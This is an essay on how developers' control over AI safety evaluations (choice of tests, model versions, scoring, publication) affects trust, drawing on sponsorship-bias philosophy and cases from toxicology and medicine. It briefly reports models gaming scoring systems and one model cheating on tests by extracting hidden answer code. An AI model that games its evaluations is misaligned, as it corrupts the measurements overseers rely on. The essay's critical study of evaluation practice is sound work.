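# Who selects the tests: sponsor control of AI safety evaluations and what it does to trust in them

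## What a developer-commissioned safety evaluation is and what the sponsor controls

An AI safety evaluation is a test or set of tests that researchers run on an AI model to learn whether it can do dangerous things, whether it tends to do them, and whether its safeguards hold. The companies that build the most capable models run many of these tests themselves and invite outside groups to run others. They publish results in a system card, a report released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards), health advice, hallucination, deception of users and dangerous capabilities, with sections on outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and by Apollo Research.

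In the system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic treats the model as able to help synthesize known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, and judges the risk in that area to be no greater than that of an earlier model, Mythos 5. The card also includes results from five tests of hacking ability, alongside outside testing by AISI. If, for simplicity, all of these count as passes, a reader can conclude that the model did well on those tests, provided nobody made a mistake. Whether the model is safe is harder to settle, because the company that sells it had a large say in which tests the reader would see.

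In a developer-commissioned evaluation, the developer is the sponsor, the party that pays for or commissions the evaluation and gains from a favourable result. Developers have lately brought in more outside evaluators, but questions about independence remain. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) looked at the growing work of these evaluators for Anthropic and OpenAI and found open questions about both the state of the science and the field's independence.

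### Who runs the tests

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists several evaluation methods: automated question sets; agent tests, in which a model works through a long task with software tools; red teaming, in which experts probe the model by hand; and uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. People inside or outside the company can run any of these.

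Developers still do much of the testing in-house, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a typical example. For a test named Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had its model estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The test is clever because the model cannot have read the answers, but outsiders cannot have read them either, so they cannot repeat it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complaining about the general practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

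A commissioned evaluation is run by an outside party at the developer's invitation and on terms they both agree to. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, divides this work into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. For confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's existing work by re-running its tests, reviewing whether they measure what they should, or examining the argument from the results to a claim of safety. To test robustness, the assessor uses their own methods or attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would. For supplementation, the assessor provides expertise the developer lacks, which the Forum acknowledges is less about judging safety claims than about building tests for the developer's own use.

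In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described its practice in similar terms. Some outside groups run open-ended tests with their own methods. Some experts try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in surveys about how much it would help a novice. Others review OpenAI's methods, as they did for gpt-oss. Anyone can download that model's weights, so the worry was that a malicious user might retrain it into something dangerous. OpenAI did the worst-case retraining itself, saying that few outsiders have the equipment, and asked assessors to criticise the procedure. It then changed the procedure, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the rest. This is a respectable way to run a review, but the developer still decides which gaps to fill.

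Some tests don't need the developer's approval, because anyone with an account can test a model once it is on sale. The startup Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control of the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. One of these assessments measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task, and the rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan has also built 12 safety tests jointly with Nvidia, so it is safer to judge the independence of each study than of the organisation. Uninvited testers also have limited access, since they get the model only after release, as sold, with the safeguards on.

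### From plan to publication

The biosecurity group SecureBio describes one commissioned evaluation in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The team first had access to the model on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December.

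The evaluation required eight choices: the risk to study, the test, the model version, the elicitation method, the evaluator, the evaluator's access and time, the scoring rule, and what the public would see. Sponsor control is the sponsor's power over these choices, though a sponsor need not use all of it. In this case, SecureBio reports that it kept autonomy over its methods, while OpenAI supplied the model versions.

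The risk in this case was biological misuse, one of three areas of dangerous capability in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), along with cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For biology, OpenAI separates the tests it used to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, a level at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards, from "additional informational assessments". SecureBio's results appear to belong to the informational group, judging by the section numbers that the blogger thezvi gives in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his reading of the card. If so, an outside result can be sound without being among the tests that OpenAI designated for the threshold decision.

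The choice of tests is hard to separate from the choice of evaluator, because evaluators bring their own tests. SecureBio used five knowledge benchmarks, two agent tasks, a refusal benchmark and its own virologists, and found mixed changes. The model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, some three points above GPT-6 Astra, but scored lower in molecular biology. Another outside group, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone and, according to thezvi, found large improvements. Both groups may well be right, since they measured different things. OpenAI printed both results, but a sponsor that hired only one group would have only that group's results.

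The version of the model tested made the biggest difference. One of SecureBio's agent tasks tests whether a model will help someone get around the checks that DNA synthesis companies run on their orders. OpenAI's first line of defence is a set of classifiers, which are filters outside the model that block biological requests. With these switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused 100%. Every variant with full production safeguards also refused 100%, and a variant stripped of biological safeguards refused none. These figures are all presumably correct and describe the same underlying model, but a reader who saw only the production figure would not have learned that, for a while, the refusals depended almost entirely on the classifiers.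 This matters to SecureBio because attackers can sometimes bypass classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. The episode also shows a benefit of commissioned testing, since no uninvited tester could have found the weakness before release.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do, such as by using better prompts, extra training or software tools. If testers make too little effort, a model that can do something dangerous may get the same result as one that can't. UK AISI admitted in its early account that it was still far from being able to claim that its testing drew out as much as a determined user would. Small differences in test conditions also change scores. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI corrected a SecureBio result for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%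 because that run had web search switched on and the comparison models' runs did not.

The length of access limits what evaluators can elicit from a model. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and final report, and seven with the updated versions. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models work on their own, had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for capability testing and used five tasks (METR, 2026). AISI estimated that its most thorough tests, which can include uplift studies, take several weeks, so a short access period rules them out. Some developers have begun to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access close to an employee's. Anthropic started such an arrangement with METR in October 2026, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

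The scoring rule can decide an evaluation's result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, that the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A clearer example is OpenAI's own test of hazardous biological knowledge on GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for biologists. Infobae reports that the model scored 78.3% when refusals earned no credit and 85.0% when every refusal counted as a correct answer, on the theory that a model may refuse questions it can answer. OpenAI's indicative threshold for high capability is 80%, so the scoring rule alone determined whether the model crossed it. OpenAI used the more cautious score.

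The last stage a sponsor can control is publication. Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI, which reviews and approves what they publish and describes this as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5 before METR signed off on the text. Redaction can go further, as it did in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its top-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal and did, so readers know that they cannot fully check the conclusions.

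### A reliable study and a safe model

The reliability of a study is different from confidence in a model's safety. Reliability is how dependably the study gives the right answer, meaning how often it detects a fault that is there and how seldom it raises a false alarm. Confidence in a model's safety is the probability a reader should assign, given everything she knows, to the model not causing serious harm in use.

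METR wrote that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that its summary did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties (roughly, whether its aims match its makers' intentions). A reader could therefore trust every number in the summary and still learn nothing from it about alignment. In its early account, UK AISI judged more broadly that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify any system as safe.

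The likelihood ratio connects the two quantities. It is the number of times more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a test looks for one dangerous fault. Sound models pass it 90% of the time, and faulty models slip through 30% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of soundness, is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. To update on a pass, the reader multiplies her earlier odds by that ratio:

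odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass if sound) / P(pass if faulty)

If she first thought the model was as likely to be sound as faulty, a pass moves her odds from 1:1 to 3:1, a 75% probability that it is sound. If she had reason for suspicion, perhaps because the previous model had the fault, and started at 1:4, the same pass moves her odds to 3:4, or about 43%, and she should still think the model is more likely faulty than sound. The test is equally reliable in both cases. Both probabilities concern a single fault, so the model could still have others that nobody tested for.

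The 90% and the 30% are properties of the test, but the reader of a system card did not watch the test. She read a report of a pass from a company that could have commissioned a different test, sent a different version of the model or kept the result to itself. Most of the dispute is about whether that report is as strong evidence as seeing the pass herself would have been.

People who doubt a commissioned evaluation usually suspect sponsorship bias, which is systematic error in research that favors the sponsor's financial interest. The web-search slip doesn't fit this definition because it was a single error, and it made the model look more knowledgeable about biology, which doesn't support a claim of safety. Sponsorship bias can occur without anyone faking a number, since consistently choosing convenient tests or versions could produce it.

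There are three main positions on how such bias affects a result. On the evidential account, biased research is wrong because it misrepresents how far the data support a hypothesis. On the social-epistemological account, it is wrong because it damages the shared standards and practices that let people rely on one another's results. On the third view, readers should judge a study by its methods and data, regardless of who paid for it.

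## The evidential account, which judges claims against data

In *What is epistemically wrong with research affected by sponsorship bias*, Reutlinger (2020) asks what is unjustified about such research, leaving morals and politics aside. According to his evidential account, the research is epistemically wrong if and only if the researchers make false claims about whether, or how strongly, their data support a hypothesis.

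The sponsor has no place in that condition. Money may explain why researchers made a false claim about their data, but the claim would be just as false if a charity had paid for the study. Intentions don't matter either. Reutlinger counts this as an advantage, because outsiders can rarely find out what researchers intended. (The tobacco industry, whose internal documents later became available, is an exception.)

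Reutlinger was building on an idea that Martin Carrier, another philosopher of science, calls "false advertising" and explains in a chapter of Kourany and Carrier's *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (2020). Researchers advertise falsely when they take a study that is good at answering one question and use it to answer another without mentioning the difference.

In one of Carrier's examples, no corporate sponsor was behind the error. In 2012 Gilles-Eric Séralini, a long-time campaigner against genetically modified crops, reported with colleagues that rats fed on modified maize and the weedkiller Roundup had more cancer. But they had designed a toxicity study, and the standard protocol for a cancer study would have required groups five times as large and a strain of rat less prone to tumours. The journal retracted the paper. When the team republished the same experiment elsewhere, they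 confined their claims to toxic effects and mentioned cancer only in passing.

Both philosophers therefore think the fault lies in what researchers claim about a study. Reutlinger thinks it somewhat inaccurate even to call an experimental design biased. In his view, a design suits some purposes and not others, and bias arises when someone claims it suits a purpose it doesn't. He tests this view on three cases from industry.

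### The insensitive rats

Manufacturers use bisphenol A in plastics and in the linings of food cans. It chemically resembles the hormone estrogen, so researchers have studied whether even low doses cause harm, including prostate cancer. Reutlinger relies on a 2005 survey of these studies by Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes, who found that about 90% of the publicly funded studies reported significant effects at low doses, while none of the industry-funded studies did.

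Vom Saal and Hughes offer the choice of rat as part of the explanation. Some industry-funded studies used a strain called CD-SD, which earlier work had shown to respond very weakly to ethinylestradiol, a synthetic estrogen. A rat that hardly responds to a strong estrogen is unlikely to respond to a low dose of a weaker one such as bisphenol A, and no study of the chemical in this strain found an effect. A few publicly funded groups had also started with the CD-SD rat but switched to more sensitive animals, such as the CF-1 mouse.

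The other part concerns positive controls, which are groups of animals given a substance already known to have the effect, so that researchers can check that their experiment would detect it. Two industry-funded studies from 1999 used DES, a synthetic estrogen known to cause cancer, for this purpose. The DES animals did not differ from the untreated ones, so the experiments had failed this check. According to vom Saal and Hughes, the published articles did not say that DES had been the positive control, and later industry-funded studies left the positive control out.

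Reutlinger can't be quite right to present the failed controls as further evidence against the rat, because both of the 1999 studies, judging by their titles, used CF-1 mice, the animal that publicly funded researchers preferred. Vom Saal and Hughes also repeated their count without any of the CD-SD studies, and the gap between funders got slightly wider: 94 of 98 government-funded studies (96%) found effects, against 0 of 8 funded by industry. Eight is a small number, but a result of 0 of 8 would be practically impossible if the industry studies had been finding effects at the government rate. So the choice of rat is a clear example of bad design, but it can't be the main reason industry's results differed. The missing controls may matter more, since an experiment that can't detect DES provides little evidence about bisphenol A, whichever animal it uses.

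The industry side also disputes that the rats were insensitive. Carrier reports the reply of George Gray and colleagues, whose 2004 study was sponsored by the American Plastics Council. They said that industry had used a standard commercial strain and standard feed, whereas vom Saal had bred his own animals, which might have become oversensitive, and fed them a diet with suspiciously high estrogen activity. Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation and Risk Assessment*, defended her own studies against similar criticism by pointing out that the US National Toxicology Program had detected estrogenic effects in the same general type of rat. Hengstler and colleagues (2011), in *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards of exposure to bisphenol A*, added that other laboratories, using more animals, had failed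 to reproduce the enlarged prostates that vom Saal's group found in CF-1 mice. Vom Saal's laboratory has since closed its colony, so nobody can check whether those mice were unusually sensitive.

Carrier answers that Gray and colleagues had to show that their own rats responded normally to estrogen, and that casting suspicion on the other side's mice does not show this. The demand seems fair, since Gray and colleagues concluded that low doses would have no effect in humans. But it doesn't answer Tyl's evidence, which is about the rats. If she is right, the strain was adequate, and the industry researchers who used it made no false claim in that respect. Anyone who wants to fault them on the evidential account has to establish the facts about the animals first.

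Regulators now differ on bisphenol A. The EU's food safety authority sharply cut the tolerable daily intake in 2023 (EFSA, *Bisphenol A and other bisphenols*), and an EU ban on the chemical in food-contact materials took effect on 20 January 2025 (European Commission, *EU prohibition on the use and trade of Bisphenol A*, 2025). In the United States, the FDA is still reviewing a petition from 2022.

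### Why a predictable result supports nothing

Suppose that the critics are right about the rats. Reutlinger then uses probability theory to show why the industry studies support nothing. Let H be the hypothesis that low doses of bisphenol A do not cause cancer in humans, E the finding of no significant effect, and K the background knowledge that the rats are insensitive. Given K, the finding supports H only if it makes H more probable than it was before:

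P(H | K, E) > P(H | K)

Bayes' theorem gives the left-hand side:

P(H | K, E) = P(H | K) × P(E | H, K) / P(E | K)

If K guarantees the finding E, because these rats would show no effect whatever the truth about humans, then P(E | H, K) and P(E | K) both equal 1. Their ratio is therefore 1, so the experiment leaves the probability of H unchanged. Researchers who present E as support for H are then making a false claim about evidential support, as Reutlinger's thesis requires.

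Background knowledge seldom guarantees a result, so Reutlinger also considers the case where K makes E very likely but not certain. Both probabilities are then close to 1, and H gains almost no support. A result is useless as evidence when we would expect it whether or not the hypothesis is true, and Reutlinger builds this condition into the formal argument in his appendix. His informal explanation, that the evidence is not surprising, is less precise. A reader may fully expect a careful company's model to pass a hard test, but the pass is still good evidence if a dangerous model would have failed.

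Some statisticians refuse to assign probabilities to hypotheses, so Reutlinger also makes the argument using the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of evidence. On her view, a result is evidence for a hypothesis only if the two fit each other and the hypothesis has passed a severe test. A severe test is one that would very probably have shown the hypothesis to be false if it were false. An experiment on animals that can't respond would never expose a false claim of safety, and Mayo writes that "such a test is no test at all". Reutlinger doesn't choose between the two schools, because the industry studies fail by either standard.

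The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous questions, then gives it a test of hazardous knowledge on which refusals earn no marks. The model scores low. A model without the knowledge would score low with probability 0.99, and a model with the knowledge would score low with probability 0.95 because it refuses nearly every question. The likelihood ratio in favour of the model lacking the knowledge is therefore 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. A reader who started at even odds should now be 51% confident that the model lacks the knowledge.

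Next, the developer removes the refusals, perhaps by further training, and repeats the test. A model that lacks the tested knowledge still scores low with probability 0.99, but a model that has it now scores low with probability only 0.10. If the score is low again, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.10 = 9.9, and a reader who started at even odds should be about 91% confident that the model lacks the knowledge.

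| Version tested | Low score if the model lacks the knowledge | Low score if it has the knowledge | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that it lacks the knowledge, from 50% | Chance of exposing a knowledgeable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With refusals | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 51% | 5% |
| Refusals removed | 0.99 | 0.10 | 9.9 | 91% | 90% |

The last column is roughly what Mayo calls severity. With refusals on, the test would detect a knowledgeable model only one time in twenty.

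Carrier would point out that the test of the refusing model is a reasonable way to learn whether the model, as sold, answers dangerous questions when someone asks them directly. The developer goes wrong only by claiming that the model doesn't know the answers, which matters a good deal if users later find a way past the refusals. OpenAI tried to avoid this mistake with its more cautious score for GPT-Rosalind-6, which counted every refusal as a correct answer.

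Positive controls would help here too. A tester could give the same refusal training to a model known to have the knowledge and see whether the test still detects that knowledge. SecureBio's DNA synthesis task had something similar. The variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards refused nothing, so the test could evidently detect a model that complies.

### Six months of a year-long study

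Critics of the bisphenol A experiment say that it could not have produced unwelcome data. In Reutlinger's next case, the researchers obtained unwelcome data and left them out. The maker of Celebrex, an arthritis drug, sponsored a year-long study comparing the drug's side effects with those of older drugs. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published results favouring Celebrex, along with an approving editorial. It later emerged that these results covered only the first six months. Over the full year, Celebrex had no advantage over older and cheaper drugs. Reutlinger takes the story from the philosopher James Robert Brown, who adds that the editorial's author was furious.

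The data from the first six months may well have been accurate, and taken alone they may have supported the claim of fewer side effects, so it is hard to say what was false. Reutlinger needs a further premise, the principle of complete local evidence. Under this principle, anyone who assesses whether a study supports a hypothesis ought to consider all the data from its experiments, in case some of the data cancel the support that the rest provide. The researchers therefore made a false claim because they treated P(H | six months of data) as the relevant probability when they had the data for P(H | the full year).

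This covers both the case where the full data don't support the hypothesis at all and the case where they support it less than the selected data do. In both cases, the researchers have overstated their evidence. If the full data support the hypothesis exactly as much as the selected data do, Reutlinger sees no bias, even though the researchers left something out. Mayo's approach also requires the principle, since the hypothesis must pass on the test's actual outcome. It doesn't matter that the hypothesis would have passed if the study had ended in month six.

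The invented AI test shows how much an omission can matter. Suppose the developer ran both versions, and the model scored low with refusals on and high with refusals removed. A high score on the second run has probability 0.90 if the model has the knowledge and 0.01 if it lacks it, so the score favours knowledge by 90 to 1. If the two results are independent given whether the model has the knowledge, the low score on the first run reduces this only to about 86 to 1. Starting from even odds, a reader who sees both results should be about 99% confident that the model has the knowledge, while one who sees only the first would think it slightly more likely that the model lacks it, even though every number she was given is correct.

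Reutlinger's principle is less demanding than Rudolf Carnap's, which required people to take account of all the evidence available to them, on any subject. Reutlinger asks researchers only to take account of the results of their own study, though he adds that the duty may extend to "a series of studies on the same subject matter". That addition matters for AI because a developer may test several versions of a model over some weeks before release. If each test counts as a separate study, the developer can leave one out entirely and still comply, but not if the tests form one series. Reutlinger doesn't say how to tell the two apart, so it is unclear how far the principle restricts a sponsor who selects from many tests.

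In practice, readers also usually can't tell whether a report's authors complied. The editorial writer was an expert and evidently didn't know that half the data were missing. Reutlinger deals with such problems by separating what makes research wrong from the signs that something may be wrong. He agrees with the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway that when people without expertise in a field oppose its consensus and have a financial or political interest in doing so, others should examine their arguments with particular suspicion. He regards these facts as signs that a claim about evidence is more likely to be false, but someone still has to look at the evidence to find out whether it is.

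### Redefining "cause"

Reutlinger's tobacco case concerns testimony rather than a new study. Sheldon Sommers was a scientist paid by the Council for Tobacco Research, which the tobacco industry funded. In a 1985 deposition, a lawyer asked him whether cigarette smoke causes lung cancer. Sommers replied that "in the scientific sense" it did not, because a cause in that sense must be both necessary and sufficient for its effect.

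On Sommers' definition, smoking is not a cause of lung cancer. Some smokers never get the disease, so smoking isn't sufficient, and some people who have never smoked do get it, so smoking isn't necessary. More studies wouldn't have helped, because a correlation, however strong, falls short of a perfect regularity and so couldn't count as evidence that smoking causes cancer on this definition.

Reutlinger replies that this isn't what scientists mean by "cause". Scientists routinely speak of causes that raise the probability of an effect or contribute to it alongside others, and the leading philosophical theories of causation allow for both. The leading theories of evidence also allow a correlation to support a causal hypothesis. Sommers therefore misdescribed the relation between data and hypothesis, although he left other people's data untouched. He denied that the data supported the hypothesis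 when they did, whereas the bisphenol A and Celebrex researchers claimed support they didn't have.

Torsten Wilholt holds, roughly, that Sommers went wrong by breaking the conventions of medical research. Reutlinger objects that a convention can itself be unjustified, and that if medicine had adopted Sommers' definition, Sommers would have broken no rule but still been wrong about the evidence.

AI evaluation has fewer settled concepts than medicine, which leaves more room for this kind of move. Suppose a developer counted a model as dangerous only if it could complete an entire attack without human help. Evidence that the model made human attackers ten times faster would then have no bearing on whether it counted as dangerous. Most people who worry about misuse would reject the definition, but they could not cite a long-established usage against it, as was possible with "cause".

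### True claims that mislead

Daniel Steel objects that sponsored researchers can mislead people without asserting anything false. *If the Facts Were Not Untruths, Their Implications Were* (2018) defines misleading claims as those that need not be false but encourage people to infer false conclusions. Such claims work because of what Steel calls inferential asymmetry. As Reutlinger describes it, the patients, doctors and insurers who read a study may lack the information, skill or time to work out what it supports. If Steel is right, research can be biased even when its authors claim nothing untrue about their data, and the evidential account is wrong.

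His example is a study of the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) in adolescents, sponsored by the drug's manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline. The results section reported 11 serious adverse effects among patients on the drug and 2 among those on a placebo. The article nevertheless concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated". There were 93 patients in the paroxetine group, so about 12% had a serious adverse effect. If "generally well tolerated" means that most patients had no serious trouble, the conclusion is true, but a busy doctor would still take it to mean that the drug is safe to prescribe.

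Reutlinger accepts that the sentence can be read this way but sees no good reason to do so in a scientific article. The natural reading is that very few patients had serious adverse effects, and not many more than on the placebo. On that reading, the data contradict the conclusion, so the authors made a false claim about their evidence and the evidential account applies after all. He compares the generous reading with Sommers' definition of "cause" because in both cases someone chose the sense of a word that suited the sponsor.

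His reviewers proposed a harder case. A company sponsors a comparison of its drug A with drug B, and the researchers correctly report that A is better by a relative measure but omit the absolute difference. For instance, if 10% of patients get worse on B and 7% on A, drug A cuts the risk by 30% in relative terms but by only three percentage points in absolute terms. The report contains no vague phrase to reinterpret, so Reutlinger falls back on complete local evidence. Following work by Jan Sprenger and Jacob Stegenga, he argues that the absolute difference is the more relevant measure for judging a treatment. The researchers had that figure, and once they take it into account, they can no longer truthfully say that the study gives *strong* support to the claim that A is more effective.

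The reply about paroxetine is convincing, because hardly anyone would call a drug well tolerated given those figures. The reply about relative risk is less convincing. It works if the researchers say that their evidence is strong, but they could report the 30% and let readers judge its strength. Reutlinger says that other kinds of misleading claims need further study, and he leaves the question of why non-experts draw false conclusions to psychologists and sociologists. Steel could fairly answer that a sponsor doesn't need to state a conclusion if it knows readers will draw it.

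SecureBio's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra show how Steel's and Reutlinger's views differ. Every variant of the model with full production safeguards refused 100% of the requests to get around DNA synthesis checks, while an early variant with the classifiers off refused 2.1%. Suppose OpenAI and SecureBio had published only the 100%. The figure is true and precise, and it supports the claim that the protected product refuses such requests, but many readers would have inferred that the model itself had learned to refuse. On Steel's view, publishing the figure alone would be misleading whatever else the testers knew. Reutlinger could also object, but only because SecureBio ran the other variants in the same evaluation, so the principle of complete local evidence covers them. If nobody had tested the model with its classifiers off, there would have been no data to omit, and he could object only if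 someone had made a false claim about what the 100% supported.

A sponsor can therefore comply with the evidential account, as Reutlinger has developed it so far, by not asking an awkward question. He acknowledges this gap, listing bias in the choice of research topic and p-hacking (trying out analyses until one gives a publishable result) as further types of sponsorship bias, and leaves it to future work to decide whether the account applies to them. For AI developers, the choice of topic includes the choice of which dangers to test for. A developer that tests its model thoroughly for biological misuse, never tests it for some other danger and reports all its results accurately has made no false claim about what its data support. It would make one if it said those results show the model is safe in general. If it merely lets readers assume this, they have no grounds for complaint under the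 evidential account.

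## The social-epistemological account, which looks to shared standards and trust

Reutlinger judges what researchers claim about their data, while the philosopher Torsten Wilholt looks to the rules they share. In *Bias and values in scientific research*, Wilholt (2009) begins by noting that people normally regard it as a scientific failing when a sponsor's interests shape a result, yet few philosophers still believe that anyone can keep all outside interests out of research. If some influence is unavoidable, it is unclear what is scientifically wrong with a sponsor's.

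*The Limits of Conventional Justification* (Ohnesorge, 2020) reconstructs his answer as the claim that biased researchers break a standard of their research community, written or unwritten, to make a preferred result more likely. The argument starts from the claim that evidence alone doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. Communities therefore settle it by convention, and sponsorship bias abuses the reliance these conventions make possible, in which researchers use results they can't check themselves.

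### How much evidence is enough

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Evidence hardly ever proves a hypothesis outright, so anyone who acts on one must first decide how probable it has to be. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the required probability depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a model that may know how to make some weapon. Let p be the probability that the model lacks the knowledge. Let R be the harm if the developer releases a model that has the knowledge, and W the loss if it withholds a model that lacks it. Releasing then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R, and withholding has an expected cost of p × W, so releasing is the better choice when

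p > R / (R + W)

If R is four times as large as W, the developer should release the model once it is more than 80% confident. If R is 99 times as large, the threshold rises to 99%. In the invented test of hazardous knowledge, a reader who removed the refusals was about 91% confident that the model lacked the knowledge, which is enough to release it under the first set of values but not the second. Further analysis of the same data won't show which set is right.

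Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, uses symbols to show how this differs from Reutlinger's question. Reutlinger asks only whether the evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. Wilholt asks whether it raises the probability above C, the level at which researchers may accept the hypothesis:

P(H | E, K) > C > P(H | K)

Probability theory doesn't supply C. The problem also arises before the end of a study. The philosopher Heather Douglas has pointed out that researchers take similar risks when they choose a significance level, describe ambiguous evidence or interpret their results.

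A sponsor can turn this to its advantage. Ohnesorge retells one of Wilholt's examples, about vinyl chloride, another ingredient of plastics. An earlier review had linked exposure to cancers of the liver and brain. The famous epidemiologist Richard Doll dismissed that review in a study funded by the Chemical Manufacturers' Association. He argued that estimates of extra deaths should exclude brain cancers because nobody had independently confirmed the link. That sounds like ordinary scientific caution. A manufacturer could add that pipes and medical instruments are useful and that a false alarm would be expensive. Many people would reject those priorities on ethical grounds, but Wilholt wanted a scientific objection.

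Sikorski (2024) thinks this difficulty is fatal. He argues that philosophers who let social and political values into the assessment of evidence must also accept funder bias as legitimate science, and concludes that they should keep such values out. Gregor Betz had earlier proposed that scientists could do this by no longer accepting or rejecting hypotheses. They can instead report a probability, or say what follows from certain assumptions, and leave the decision to somebody else.

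Ohnesorge doubts that hedging removes the problem. The UN's climate panel hedges its findings according to elaborate rules, but its fourth report made no prediction about the melting of the West Antarctic ice because the relevant study had not yet passed peer review. Leaving the study out was a choice about which error to risk. Hedging also wouldn't have caught Doll, who was already cautious. Hedging would still improve many system cards, since a reader can do more with a probability than with the word "safe". But somebody has to decide whether to release the model, and needs a value for C to do so.

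### Why researchers settle it together

In a later chapter, *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, Wilholt argues that there is often no single most reliable method that could settle the matter, and he uses HIV testing to show why. He imagines testing all 80 million people in Germany, of whom about 40,000 have the virus, with a rapid test that catches every infection but wrongly flags 0.3% of uninfected people. He compares it with a fake test that always gives a negative result.

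| | Infections missed | Healthy people flagged | Share of results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid test | 0 | 239,880 | 99.70% |
| Fake test | 40,000 | 0 | 99.95% |

A fake test can be right more often than a real one and still be useless. If dangerous models were rare, a safety evaluation that passed every model would usually be right, but it would never catch a dangerous one. The kind of error a method makes therefore matters as well as the number, and an evaluation that passes fewer dangerous models will usually fail more safe ones.

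Wilholt adds a third quantity, power, the rate at which a method gives definite answers for a given amount of effort. If scientists demanded a significance level of 0.01 instead of 0.05, their results would be more reliable, but they would have far fewer of them. No formula determines how to balance these three quantities. The right balance depends on how much a correct answer is worth and how much damage each kind of mistake would do.

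Each scientist could strike her own balance, but her colleagues would then have to guess her values before they could use her results. Wilholt thinks science could hardly work that way. One article about a detector at the Large Hadron Collider lists 2,926 authors, and many research groups form for a single study and so have no track record. Scientific communities deal with this by adopting common rules. Toxicologists, for instance, expect an animal experiment to include a positive control, and medical researchers expect a clinical trial to appear in a public register before it starts.

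Wilholt also discusses a rule that German plant biotechnologists proposed in 2009, under which every safety experiment on genetically modified organisms would have to start from a causal hypothesis. The rule would make researchers less likely to mistake a chance correlation for an effect, but more likely to miss a real effect that nobody had thought of. Someone who would rather have the false alarms could still use the results, because she would know which error the rule made more likely. In that sense, agreeing on a rule matters more than which rule it is. But Wilholt considers such standards only partly conventional, because a community that adopts one is also trying to find the right balance.

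Because rules can't cover everything, Wilholt (2013) adds in *Epistemic Trust in Science* that trusting a researcher, in the best case, includes relying on her to have the right attitude to the possible consequences of her work. A reader who worries more about a missed cancer than about a lost product needs the researcher to share that priority, and a sponsor's money gives the reader a reason to wonder whether she does.

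This account explains what is wrong with a sponsored study that breaks the rules. Other researchers read it assuming that its authors took the usual risks of error, but they actually took the ones that suited their sponsor. If toxicologists expect a positive control, for example, the bisphenol A researchers who left it out were relying on trust that other researchers had earned by including one.

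### When the convention is at fault

Reutlinger objects that a community can agree on a bad rule. Leefmann illustrates the difficulty with the insensitive rats. If the rule against using them rested only on agreement, it would be hard to say what scientific mistake the researchers made by using them. But if the rule exists because such rats can't show the effect, that fact seems to explain the mistake without the convention.

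Ohnesorge replies that agreement can justify a standard for a while, and he takes his model from the history of the thermometer. Nineteenth-century physicists had to choose whether the expansion of mercury, air or alcohol should define the temperature scale. Ideally they would have chosen the substance that expanded most evenly as it warmed, but they couldn't identify it without a thermometer. So they settled on a standard for convenience, and later found evidence for preferring one substance by comparing them with one another. Ohnesorge wants scientists to treat their conventions about inductive risk the same way and test them as soon as they can.

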